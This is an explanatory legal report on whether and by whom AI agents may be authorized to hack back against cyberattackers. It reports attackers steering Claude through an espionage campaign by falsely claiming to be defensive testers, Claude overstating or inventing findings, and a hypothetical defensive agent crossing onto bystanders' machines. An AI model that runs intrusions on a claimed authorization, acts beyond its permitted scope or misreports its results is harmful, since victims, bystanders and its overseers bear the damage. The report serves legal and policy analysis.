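# Who may authorize AI agents to strike back at cyberattackers

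## What an offensive countermeasure is and whose permission it needs

An offensive countermeasure, commonly called a "hack back", is a response to a cyberattack that involves acting on another party's computer without the owner's consent. A company whose customer data was stolen might break into the thieves' server to see what they took, wipe the stolen files, or shut the server down. American law generally forbids private companies to do any of this on their own initiative, chiefly through the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main United States statute against hacking. Proposals to loosen the ban go back more than a decade, and on 12 August 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum creating a programme for vetted companies, under government control, to conduct such operations against foreign criminal groups.

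Much of the work could now be done by AI agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out a series of actions with software tools, with little or no human input between steps. Attackers' agents have broken into networks within a couple of hours. A company that wants to strike back with its own agent needs to settle who can give it permission and how much of the decision it may then leave to software.

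### Attacks run by AI agents

In the best documented case, Anthropic detected in September 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using its AI model Claude to attack roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, peaking at several operations per second, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

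More attacks on governments followed. *AI-Cyber Operations*, an article in the online law and security journal Just Security, lists a month-long operation that began in December 2025, in which attackers again used Claude, this time against several Mexican agencies. It also lists an August 2026 attack on Taiwan in which China-linked groups are the suspects.

Criminals gained similar capabilities in July 2026, when a developer released ARTEX, a free program that turns a plain-language goal into commands for a team of agents. The developer said it was for authorized security testing and withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) linked ARTEX to thefts from South Korean financial institutions that exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people. In some ARTEX intrusions, attackers went from choosing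 a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. On 22 October, the European Commission detected an attack that reportedly involved the same tool. The attack disrupted payroll and other personnel systems for more than ten days, according to Martin (2026) in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*.

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Its officials attributed this to speed, persistence and low cost, but said that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These findings strongly support faster defence but give rather weak support for striking back.

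The same trend also makes it harder to strike back at the right target. Attribution, or finding out who is behind an attack, has long relied on the attackers' tools and level of skill. Analysts cited in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) said that hackers increasingly build new software for each target, which leaves fewer familiar tools to recognize. Skill has also become a less reliable clue. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned and found that the old ways of telling high-risk from low-risk attackers work less well, because agents can now chain together so many parts of an attack.

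### From one's own network to other people's machines

A defender can start with measures inside its own network, such as blocking an address, cancelling a stolen password or recording all incoming and outgoing traffic. It can also set up a honeypot, a fake system or file that attracts intruders and raises an alarm when they touch it. A sinkhole redirects traffic bound for a malicious domain to the defender's own server, which cuts infected machines off from the people controlling them. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026), written by three lawyers at an American firm, describes an IT team that catches fraudsters trying to trick a finance chief into a payment. Working within its own systems, the team builds a plausible website, asks the fraudsters to enter their bank details there, and records their internet addresses and browser information as they do.

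Some tools start on the defender's network and end up acting on the attacker's machine. A canary token is a digital tripwire inside a file that reports back when somebody opens the file. If a thief takes the file, the token may keep reporting from the thief's machine. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute, arranges eight tactics from defensive to offensive. It places tracking beacons in the middle group, along with booby traps, which wipe the memory of a computer used to break into the network or take data from it. A booby trap runs the defender's code on the thief's machine and does damage there, even though the defender never types a command on it.

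Past this point lie offensive countermeasures in the full sense, and they come in three kinds:

- **Counter-intrusion** is entering a system to look around or copy data.
- **Disruption** is stopping a system from working, either by shutting it down from within or by flooding it with junk traffic from outside.
- **Deletion** is erasing data or software on a system.

One operation can involve all three, since an agent usually has to enter a server before it can erase anything there. The kinds differ most in how far their effects can be undone. An administrator can often restart a disabled server. Erased data can be recovered only if somebody kept a copy, and erasing it may also destroy evidence that police needed. Copying leaves the original in place, but the person who copied a stranger's files can't be made to forget what they saw.

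Writers often use "hack back" more loosely than this. Raghavan and colleagues note that the term has come to include placing decoys on one's own network and infiltrating criminal forums under a false name, and Aspen Digital applies it to the whole range of measures it discusses. This muddles arguments about permission, because a decoy on the defender's own server needs no outsider's consent, while wiping a server in another country may need consent from several people.

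### The four-server example

An invented case, close to one that Raghavan and colleagues use, combines the difficulties. A ransomware gang breaks into a US email company, copies customers' messages, encrypts the company's files and demands money for the decryption keys. The company's AI agent uses the logs to trace the attack to four control servers, which the gang uses to send instructions to the machines it has infected.

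| Control server | Where it is | Whose it is | Who else relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rented servers | Country B | A hosting company, which rents them to the gang | Nobody |
| Hospital server | Country C | A hospital, which does not know that the gang is inside | Staff and patients |
| Cloud machine | United States | A cloud provider, which rents the gang one virtual machine | Other customers on the same hardware |

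The hospital's computer is a hijacked server, meaning that it belongs to an innocent party and attackers use it without that party's knowledge. Attackers commonly use such servers, and Raghavan and colleagues list corporate servers, academic networks and personal devices among the systems through which sophisticated attackers route their operations. The cloud machine poses a different problem. It is a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and one physical host runs many of these for unrelated customers. An attack on one can therefore affect the hardware that the rest share.

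The agent has found a flaw in the gang's control software, which is identical on all four servers. The agent could use this flaw to copy the stolen messages and the decryption keys. It could also disable the servers, or erase the messages and the gang's tools from them.

The agent begins with four internet addresses, not the facts in the table. An address usually leads to a network and a rough location, but it does not show whether the person using the machine rents it or has broken into it. In a notice of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), the FBI also warned that a cloud address seen in an attack may later pass to a harmless service, and advised organizations to vet the suspect addresses it listed before even blocking them. Even after finding the servers, the company does not know who the gang's members are, where they live,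 or whether a government backs them.

### Four meanings of "authorization"

If someone at the email company says the agent is "authorized" to enter the four servers, the word could mean any of four things.

It could mean that the **owner of the computer** has consented. Security firms routinely rely on such consent when a client hires them to try to break into its own systems. The hospital might agree to let the company's agent in once someone has told it what is happening.

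It could mean that the company has **authority under domestic law**, from a statute, a court order or an official with the power to approve the act. The example involves at least three bodies of domestic law, because the servers are in three countries, each with its own rules on hacking.

A third possibility is that a **state is entitled under international law** to do this to another state, or to have it done. International lawyers use "countermeasure" in a different sense, to mean an otherwise unlawful act by which an injured state presses a wrongdoing state to stop and repair the harm. Only governments may take these state countermeasures, and a robbed email company is not a party to the legal relationship between the two states.

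Last, it could mean only that the **operator has instructed the software** by typing the goal, supplying the passwords and setting the tools to run.

Having one of these does not supply the others. The White House's August memorandum, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), refers to authorization in two senses: it sets up a programme "to authorize" companies to conduct surveillance operations, and it defines those operations as entering systems "without authorization from the owner or operator". The companies would therefore act with the government's permission in place of the owner's consent. International law is a separate question. Another clause requires all activity in the programme to respect the international obligations of the United States, and approval from Washington cannot by itself determine what country B is bound to tolerate on its territory.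 Conversely, even if the United States were entitled to act against country B, the email company's staff would still need permission under American law.

The owner's consent comes closest to settling more than one question at once, because hacking laws largely depend on it. An American statute of 2015, for example, lets a company run defensive measures on another organization's system if that organization agrees in writing. But a party can consent only to what it has authority over, so the hospital can give permission for its own server but not for anyone else's. The provider, the gang and the neighbouring customers all have some claim to the cloud host or to what is on it, and it is far from clear whose consent would be enough.

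An operator's instruction carries the least legal weight and is the easiest to fake. The Chinese group in the 2025 campaign told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were carrying out defensive tests, but the owners of the targeted networks had not given permission. The FBI's December notice describes a cruder version of the trick, in which attackers' programs may identify themselves to websites with labels containing words such as "authorized" and "security-scan".

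### How much a human decides

Legal permission goes to people and companies, and someone then has to turn it into limits on what the agent does. How often a human has a say matters a good deal. An agent normally consists of an AI model and a harness, the surrounding software that gives the model tools and memory. As Johnson explains, the harness also determines when a human operator has to step in. There are three broad settings for human involvement.

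Under **approval of each action**, the agent proposes a command and waits until a person accepts it. In the four-server case, someone would see the command to enter the hospital's server before it ran, but that helps only if they can tell the server belongs to a hospital. Approval also takes time. The cyber agencies of Britain, the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand warn that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than humans can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. No one can read several commands a second. The company could slow its agent to a human pace, but it would then lose much of the benefit of using an agent.

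Under **approval of an operation**, a person approves a target and a plan, and the agent chooses the steps. The August 2026 memorandum requires written approval for each operation before a company may act, and as Just Security points out, its text does not rule out using agents. The attackers of 2025 worked similarly, but they divided the operation into stages with a human decision between them. In one sequence Anthropic reconstructed, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, building a way in and using it, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. For the theft of a database, Claude spent two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

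A reviewer may need only a few minutes to judge a good summary, but in that campaign the agent also wrote the summary. Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, and the attackers lost time as a result. If a defender's agent made a similar mistake about who controls a server, and a reviewer approved an operation based on it, the agent could break into a bystander's computer.

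Under a **standing mandate**, nobody approves individual operations. The mandate sets out in writing the agent's targets, permitted acts, duration and conditions for stopping, and the agent acts whenever events fall within those limits. For defence of their own networks, the FBI already recommends that organizations set their systems to revoke stolen credentials and isolate infected machines automatically, with staff reviewing the results afterwards. Baldoni (2026), in *Fighting AI with AI*, wants governments to approve limited categories of automatic defence in advance, including blocking connections and redirecting traffic, because a defender who waits for a human will be too late. He would exclude entering an adversary's or a third country's infrastructure, which he thinks requires government authorization.

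That boundary is easier to define than to build into an agent. Raghavan and colleagues imagine an intruder who has taken over a switch or server inside a company's network. The company's agent, which scans the network continuously and has a list of measures approved in advance, may treat the compromised device as another system to query and act on. If it then follows the intruder's connection outward, it may apply the same measures to a third party's computer. The agent's commands can be identical on both sides of the boundary, so unless the mandate identifies which machines belong to the company, the commands don't show where the company's own permission ends.

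## Why a private counterattack is normally a crime

The email company could solve most of its legal problem by getting each owner's consent. But the gang won't consent, and the hospital may take days to find someone with the authority to do so. Without consent, the company needs statutory permission or, failing that, a legal excuse, and American law offers very little of either.

### The offences in the CFAA

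The CFAA, section 1030 of title 18 of the United States Code, contains seven groups of offences. The Congressional Research Service describes them as protecting computers from trespass, threats, damage, espionage and use in fraud. The offences covering trespass and damage matter most to a company that strikes back.

Paragraph (a)(2) makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and thereby obtain information from a "protected computer". That term includes any machine used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce, according to the text on govinfo, the government's online library of federal documents. It also covers machines abroad if their use affects American commerce or communication, so nearly anything on the internet qualifies. A first offence carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage, was furthering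 another crime or civil wrong, or took information worth more than $5,000. A company retrieving its customers' correspondence could easily meet one of those conditions.

Paragraph (a)(5)(A) covers anyone who knowingly sends a program, code or command and so intentionally damages a protected computer without authorization. The offender doesn't have to enter the machine, so flooding it with junk traffic from outside is enough. Damage means "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data, programs or systems. Stopping a server and erasing a file both count, and Congress made no exception for files that belong to criminals. Two related offences apply to people who break in. One covers those who recklessly cause damage, and the other covers those who cause damage and loss, even if they weren't reckless.

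The maximum prison sentence for intentional damage rises from one year to ten if the act causes any of six harms. These include losses of at least $5,000, damage to ten or more protected computers within a year, and actual or potential impairment of somebody's medical care, so the hospital server is the most dangerous of the four to touch. Attempts are also crimes, so the company can still be guilty if its agent fails to get in. Courts have not settled how the intent requirement applies when an agent chooses the command.

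These paragraphs apply regardless of who attacked first. Congress wrote an exception, section 1030(f), for any "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of an American law enforcement or intelligence agency. Police officers with a warrant can rely on it. A robbed email company is neither kind of agency. The August 2026 programme depends on whether a company working under an agency's direction can share the exception.

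The Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), but in a way that barely helps private counterattackers. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, looked up a licence plate in a police database in return for money. He had a valid login, but his department's rules forbade that use of it. Six of the nine justices held that he had not violated the CFAA. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) explains that a person who may obtain information for some purposes does not break this law by obtaining it for others. Under the test, which Justice Amy Coney Barrett called "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", a person either can or cannot enter a system, or a particular area within it (quoted in Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*). Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking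 Law* notes that the Court left open how someone must get round a gate to commit the offence.

Unlike Van Buren, who had a login, the email company has no permission to use any part of the four servers, and its agent would get in by exploiting a flaw, so it would clearly be going round a closed gate. The one exception might be data that the gang has carelessly left public. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization", as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts. If the stolen messages were in a folder that anyone could open with a web browser, the agent could probably download them in that circuit without committing the trespass offence. The argument would fail if the agent had to guess a password.

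### What counts as a defensive measure

Congress came closest to a general law on self-protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The act mainly protects companies that share information about threats. It also lets a private company operate a "defensive measure" on its own systems, or on another organization's systems with written consent, even if another law would otherwise prohibit it.

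A defensive measure is any action, device or technique, applied to an information system or the information on it, that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat or weakness. Congress excluded any measure that destroys, renders unusable, substantially harms or gives unauthorized access to a system, or to data on it, when the system's owner has not consented. Without that exclusion, the definition would cover a good deal of hacking back. All three kinds of offensive countermeasure fall within the exclusion.

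The exclusion also covers booby traps, because it depends on whose system is harmed. A beacon that only reports an internet address is harder to classify. It does no obvious damage, but it runs on somebody else's computer, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that is unauthorized access.

The act has an expiry date and has lapsed twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). As of early December 2026, a stopgap keeps it in force until 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend its liability protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will accept a long-term renewal only if it adds a provision on speech, which has led to a deadlock (Roll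 Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). A third lapse would not legalize hacking back, because the CFAA would remain unchanged. But companies would lose their express permission for measures on their own networks, and would be somewhat less sure that ordinary defence is legal.

### Self-defence, stolen property and necessity

A defendant who has no permission may still have a defense. For example, a householder may push a burglar out, and the owner of a stolen bicycle may sometimes take it back. In *The Hackback Debate* (2012), an exchange on a law firm's blog, Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, and the law professors Orin Kerr and Eugene Volokh debated how far such defenses apply to computers.

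Baker noted that the CFAA does not define "authorization". He argued that a company keeps its rights in its data after a thief has copied it, and that those rights give it at least some authority to enter the machine where the data now sits. Kerr replied that authorization concerns the computer and comes from whoever owns or runs it, so rights in a file do not include a right to enter every machine that holds a copy. If they did, a record company could break into any laptop it believed to contain a pirated song.

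Kerr's reading fits the statute better. The offence in paragraph (a)(2) is accessing *a computer* without authorization, and the paragraph mentions information only as what the intruder obtains. *Van Buren*, decided nine years after the exchange, also supports his reading, because the gates in Barrett's test control access to systems and to areas within them.

Volokh argued that a victim who strikes back might have a defence under general criminal law even though the text of the CFAA doesn't provide one. Federal courts recognize self-defence although federal statutes seldom mention it. They might also recognize defence of property, which a victim who used measured means to stop an attack could then invoke. Kerr doubted that a defence built around physical force against intruders extends to breaking into computers. The point is essentially untested in American courts.

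Even if a court agreed with Volokh, the defence would still require an attack that was under way or about to happen, and a response no greater than the danger required. Disabling a server while it floods a company's network might qualify. But in the email company's case, the gang has already taken the messages and encrypted the files by the time the agent finds the four servers. The company can also cut off its own infected machines without entering anyone else's.

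Recovering stolen property has separate rules, and they fit data badly. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law, allows owners in some circumstances to enter another person's land, at a reasonable time and in a reasonable manner, to retrieve their own goods. This is a defence to a civil claim for trespass, and the owner generally has to pay for any harm done to an innocent landholder. The rule also presupposes that retrieving the goods deprives the thief of them. If the agent copies the stolen messages, the gang still has them, and even if it deletes them, the gang may have another copy. The decryption keys never belonged to the company, so taking them would not be recovering its own property.

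Necessity, the defence of having chosen the lesser evil, looks more promising when lives are at risk. Courts that allow it usually require an imminent harm, good reason to think the act would avert it, and no lawful alternative. If the email company also carried messages for an ambulance service, and the keys on the rented servers were the only way to restore those messages that night, a judge or jury might well sympathize. But the Supreme Court remarked in *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001) that it was an open question whether federal courts may recognize necessity where a statute does not provide for it. The defence would also fail for most companies because they could lawfully restore a backup, call the FBI or ask the hosting company to act.

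The three excuses share a weakness that Kerr identified in *Virtual Crime, Virtual Deterrence* (2005). Attackers can disguise where an attack comes from, so a right to strike back would expose innocent third parties to the victims' retaliation. Unlike a householder, who can usually see the burglar, the email company's agent sees only internet addresses, and one of the four leads to a hospital.

The Justice Department agrees with Kerr about the result. In guidance last revised in 2018, it tells victims of cyber incidents not to enter or damage another system that appears to be involved, because doing so is probably illegal whatever the motive. But prosecutors don't always bring charges. After hackers in China broke into Google in 2009, the company's engineers got into a computer in Taiwan that they suspected of being the source and found evidence of attacks on other companies, the *New York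 Times* reported in January 2010. Google was never charged. Another company that did the same would depend on a prosecutor's discretion and have no right to the same treatment.

### Whose permission counts when software acts for a user

An AI agent may have different permissions from the person it acts for, a complication that Baker, Kerr and Volokh did not have to consider. The Ninth Circuit dealt with a commercial version of this problem in *Amazon v. Perplexity* on 4 August 2026.

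Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to click. The user's own browser communicates with Amazon throughout, according to Ropes & Gray. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that it would not authorize Perplexity's AI products to use its store. Perplexity declined to make the assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it, and Amazon sued in November 2025.

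Amazon initially won an injunction against Perplexity. Judge Maxine Chesney issued it on 9 March 2026, relying on an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity's Comet browser entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's (eWeek, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). Under that reasoning, a customer cannot authorize an agent to access a site if the site's owner has refused it access.

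The appeals court lifted the injunction because it concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes. The CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the court held that the assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution. The ruling therefore did not depend on whether a customer's permission can override the owner's refusal.

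The judges limited the ruling to the CFAA and the record before them, and added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that the decision weakened owners' ability to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems, according to a summary by MLex (2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That could matter because much of the ruling depends on how the product works.

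The ruling is bad for a company that wants to strike back, because if an agent is a tool, the company using it is the one that accesses the target. The company cannot blame the software for entering the hospital's server. A security contractor might be liable too. Perplexity escaped because its servers never contacted Amazon's, and Ropes & Gray expect that the result may differ for an agent designed to communicate directly with someone else's system. They also think the distinction between tool and person may not hold as agents become more autonomous. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman suggests that a software provider that does enough to facilitate its users' acts will become the legally relevant actor, though nobody yet knows how much is enough.

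Even a ruling that a user's permission is enough would not have helped the email company. Amazon had given its shoppers accounts, but no owner of the four servers has given the company any comparable access.

### The bills that would have created a defence

Representatives Tom Graves, a Republican, and Kyrsten Sinema, a Democrat, tried to change the law in October 2017 with the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act. Graves reintroduced the bill, nearly unchanged, in June 2019 with Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat.

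The bill would have exempted beacons from the CFAA, provided that they originated on the defender's computer, were taken by an intruder, and neither destroyed data nor opened a back door. It would also have given victims of *persistent* intrusions a defence to prosecution if they entered the attacker's computer without authorization to gather information for any of three purposes: identifying the attacker for the authorities, disrupting continued attacks on their own networks, or watching the attacker's methods to build better defences.

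The defence did not cover intentionally destroying someone else's information, recklessly causing injury or financial loss, threatening public health or safety, or affecting certain government systems. It also excluded intentionally gaining remote access to an "intermediary computer", one that the attacker used but neither owned nor primarily controlled, such as a hijacked server.

Under the bill, a defender had to notify an FBI-led task force and wait for an acknowledgement before acting. The notice had to describe the breach, the target, and the steps planned to preserve evidence and protect intermediaries. The acknowledgement only confirmed receipt, and the FBI did not have to approve the plan. The bill also set up a two-year pilot in which companies could ask for a review beforehand. The defence did not protect anyone from civil suits by Americans, and the scheme would have expired after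 two years.

Neither version got a vote in committee, so there is no official record of why the bill failed, but some of the opposition was public. Admiral Michael Rogers, then director of the National Security Agency, told Congress in 2017 that he was wary of putting more gunfighters on the streets of the Wild West. Critics feared that companies would hit the wrong target or provoke a foreign government. Despite its title, the bill would also have given defenders little legal certainty. It created a defence under one federal statute, and its findings urged defenders to take care not to break the law of the country where the attacker's computer was located.

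In June 2021 Senators Steve Daines, a Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, introduced a far more modest bill, the Study on Cyber-Attack Response Options Act. It would have given the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to report on the benefits and risks of letting companies take "proportional actions" against attackers under a federal agency's oversight. The department would also have considered which companies might qualify and how certain they should be about the attacker's identity. Congress did not pass this bill either.

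### Other countries' laws

Three of the four servers are outside the United States, and changing the CFAA would not change the criminal law there. Countries B and C very probably forbid the same acts, because hacking laws follow a common pattern. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention on Cybercrime (2001) requires about 80 countries, including the United States, to criminalize intentionally accessing a computer system "without right", damaging or deleting data, and seriously hindering a system's operation. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, contains similar offences and could bind more countries. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth ratification.

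The words "without right" allow for exceptions. The official commentary on the Budapest Convention mentions consent, self-defence and necessity as grounds on which a country may treat an act as lawful. But each country decides this for itself, so the email company would need to know which defences B and C each allow, and its agent would need to identify which country it was in.

If country C were the United Kingdom, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 would apply. Under it, access is unauthorized if the person neither controls access to the machine nor has consent from somebody who does. Simple unauthorized access carries up to two years in prison, and impairing a computer, intentionally or recklessly, carries up to ten. A person who knowingly does an unauthorized act and recklessly causes serious disruption of health services faces up to 14 years, or life if the act puts lives at serious risk.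 The law also covers people abroad who target computers in Britain. An American engineer may run little practical risk while staying in the United States, but might run more when changing planes in London.

### The four servers under these rules

The table assumes that no owner has consented. It compares current American law with the 2019 bill, which would have changed the result only for computers under the gang's own control.

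| What the agent does | CFAA today | 2019 bill: rented servers | 2019 bill: hospital server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the messages and keys | Crime: unauthorized access | Defence, if the purpose is to identify, stop or watch the gang | No defence |
| Disables the server | Crime: damage | Unclear | No defence |
| Erases the stolen messages | Crime: damage | Unclear | No defence |
| Erases the gang's tools | Crime: damage | No defence | No defence |

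The unclear entries result from the bill's loose drafting. The bill covered entering a computer to *gather information* in order to disrupt an attack, which may or may not include shutting the computer down. Graves's office said the bill would let companies retrieve and destroy stolen files, but neither act is among the three permitted purposes. The exclusion for destroying information applied only to information that did not belong to the victim, which implies that a company could erase its own data. But the messages here belong at least partly to the email company's customers.

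Under the bill, the two rented servers and the virtual machine in the American cloud would probably have counted as the attacker's computers, because the gang has primary control of them even though other companies own the hardware. But the physical host that runs the virtual machine belongs to the cloud provider. If a command crashed that host, it would harm the other customers on it, and the email company could lose its defence. The bill would not have protected the company from prosecution in country B.

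Consent affects what is lawful here more than the bill would have. The cloud provider can suspend the gang's virtual machine itself, and the hosting company in country B may be able to suspend the rented servers if it cooperates. The hospital can clean its own server or, if local law allows, agree in writing to let the agent in. That agreement should state whether the agent may disable and erase as well as copy data, because permission to inspect the server doesn't cover switching it off.

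## Permission from a court: takedown orders and deletion warrants

The cloud provider in the four-server example may not want to cut off a paying customer at another company's request, but a court order gives it a reason to. American judges authorize action against cyberattackers in two ways. In a civil case, a company sues the attackers and gets an order that transfers their domain names to it and enlists other firms to cut the attackers off. In a criminal investigation, a judge issues a warrant that lets the FBI reach into victims' computers and delete the malware there. Neither route gives a private company the right to break into a computer.

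### Suing attackers nobody can name

A company needs a legal claim before it can ask for an order. The CFAA provides one by letting people who suffer damage or loss from hacking sue. Companies usually add other claims. According to Raghavan and colleagues, Microsoft relied on copyright, trademark, electronic privacy and state tort law in its 2020 case against Trickbot, a criminal network that spread ransomware.

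Google's case against BadBox 2.0 gives a good picture of what the court then needs to hear. BadBox is a botnet, a group of infected machines under one operator's control, and it contained more than ten million devices. Google sued "Does 1–25" in New York, and on 30 May 2025 the court issued a temporary restraining order without hearing from them. A longer-lasting preliminary injunction followed on 27 June. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2025), Google had to establish four things:

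- It would suffer irreparable harm without an order.
- It was likely to win, or had at least raised a substantial question.
- The balance of hardships tipped in its favour.
- An order would serve the public interest.

The court thought the harm irreparable partly because the operators were unlikely to pay damages. It also found no legitimate reason to let them go on spreading malware.

To get an order without notifying the other side, a company must also give specific facts showing that serious harm would occur before that side could respond, and its lawyer must explain why the court should not require notice. In botnet cases, lawyers usually say that operators who hear about the lawsuit will move to other servers.

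The defendants can contest the order later, but they would have to come forward to do it. In November 2025 Google asked for an injunction against Lighthouse, a phishing operation that it said reached 121 countries. Judge Victor Marrero asked whether Google had communicated with any of the defendants, and Google's lawyer said the company had only served them with the papers. Marrero granted the injunction on the spot, according to Inner City Press (2025). When nobody argues the other side, a judge depends heavily on the company's account of the facts.

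### What the company can seize, and who does the work

In the BadBox case, the court ordered domain registries, which keep the master lists of names under endings such as .com, to move the listed domains into an account Google controlled. The registries normally had three business days to comply. Google could then redirect traffic for those domains, for instance to a sinkhole.

The court was less strict with hosting companies. It let Google serve them the order with a request to make their best efforts to block traffic, disable the servers and stop the operators from renting new ones, all without warning the operators. Google could also ask them to preserve the machines as evidence and hand over any records that identified the operators. If a listed domain held innocent material, the host was to move the material to a new domain and tell its owner.

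Google deposited a $75,000 bond, which under the federal rules covers the losses of a party that the court has wrongly restrained. Innocent users are not parties, so the bond probably would not help them.

A similar order could get the virtual machine in the American cloud shut down and might help to identify the gang. But it would not let the email company's agent copy the stolen messages or the decryption keys, and a duty to preserve evidence is nearly the opposite of permission to delete it.

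Other cases followed much the same pattern, with different firms doing the work. Microsoft's investigators watched computers infected with Trickbot connect to control servers and so learned the servers' exact addresses. Bajak's *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* (2020) reports that a federal court in Virginia granted an order on 6 October 2020. The order let Microsoft and its partners disable those addresses, make the servers' contents inaccessible, suspend services to the operators and block them from buying or leasing more servers. Microsoft's *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020) says telecommunications providers around the world helped carry out the order.

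In September 2025, Microsoft used a court order from New York to seize 338 websites belonging to RaccoonO365, a subscription service for stealing Microsoft passwords. Health-ISAC, which shares threat information among healthcare organizations, joined the lawsuit because criminals had used the service against at least 20 healthcare organizations in the United States. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare helped take the sites down. Microsoft also identified a man in Nigeria as the service's leader, but could only refer him to law enforcement.

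In January 2026, Google acted against IPIDEA, which sold access to other people's internet connections so that customers could hide where their traffic came from. In a single week, Google saw more than 550 groups of attackers using it. Google obtained court orders against the domains that IPIDEA used to control devices and to advertise (Uren, 2026, *Google's Cyber Disruption Unit Kicks Its First Goal*). It also used its own security software to protect Android phones, which didn't require a court order. In July, it disabled Google accounts that a similar network, NetNut, used to control infected devices. Google (2026) justified this under its terms of service, and noted that such networks can recover by buying capacity from competitors.

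### The No-IP seizure

Court approval did not prevent a large mistake in 2014. No-IP provides dynamic DNS, a service that gives a computer a fixed name even when its internet address changes. People use it to reach home security cameras and small servers. Criminals were also using it to control infected machines, so Microsoft secretly sued No-IP's owner, Vitalwerks. On 30 June, Microsoft took control of 23 No-IP domains under an order from a federal judge in Nevada.

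Microsoft planned to block the malicious names under those domains and let all other traffic through. It had listed more than 18,400 names, though No-IP could find only a little over 2,000 of them still active, according to Krebs on Security (2014). But Microsoft's servers could not handle the billions of queries that No-IP received each day. Nearly 5 million names stopped working, and 1.8 million customer websites and devices became unreachable, according to No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014).

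Microsoft said the next morning that it had fixed the problem, but No-IP disputed this. On 2 July, after No-IP's lawyers contacted it, Microsoft agreed to have the registries return the domains. No-IP got 22 back that day and the last on 3 July, but some users waited nearly a week for service, according to Lemos (2014) in *No-IP Domain System Users Return Online After Microsoft Takedown*. The two companies then settled on confidential terms. Microsoft blamed "a technical error" and accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly been involved with the malware.

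EFF, a digital rights group, put much of the blame on the secrecy. Microsoft had told the judge that it would let traffic through to other names, "if there are any such sub-domains at all". No-IP could have quickly corrected that. EFF argued that Microsoft may have had good reason to keep the lawsuit from the criminals, but not from the company whose business it was seizing.

 

EFF also objected that a restraining order binds only the parties, their agents and people acting in concert with them, and that the registries were none of these. In the BadBox case, the New York court based its order to the registries on the All Writs Act, which lets federal courts order third parties to help carry out their decisions. That answers the legal objection, but a judge in a secret hearing must still rely on the plaintiff's assurance that its equipment can handle the load.

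### Warrants to delete malware

Only the government can ask for a search warrant. A magistrate judge can ordinarily issue one only for property in the judge's own district, which is a problem when malware has spread across the country. However, in investigations of computer damage under the CFAA, Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure lets one judge authorize remote searches of all the damaged computers if they are in five or more districts. The FBI treats the malware as evidence and an instrument of the crime, so deleting it counts as part of a seizure.

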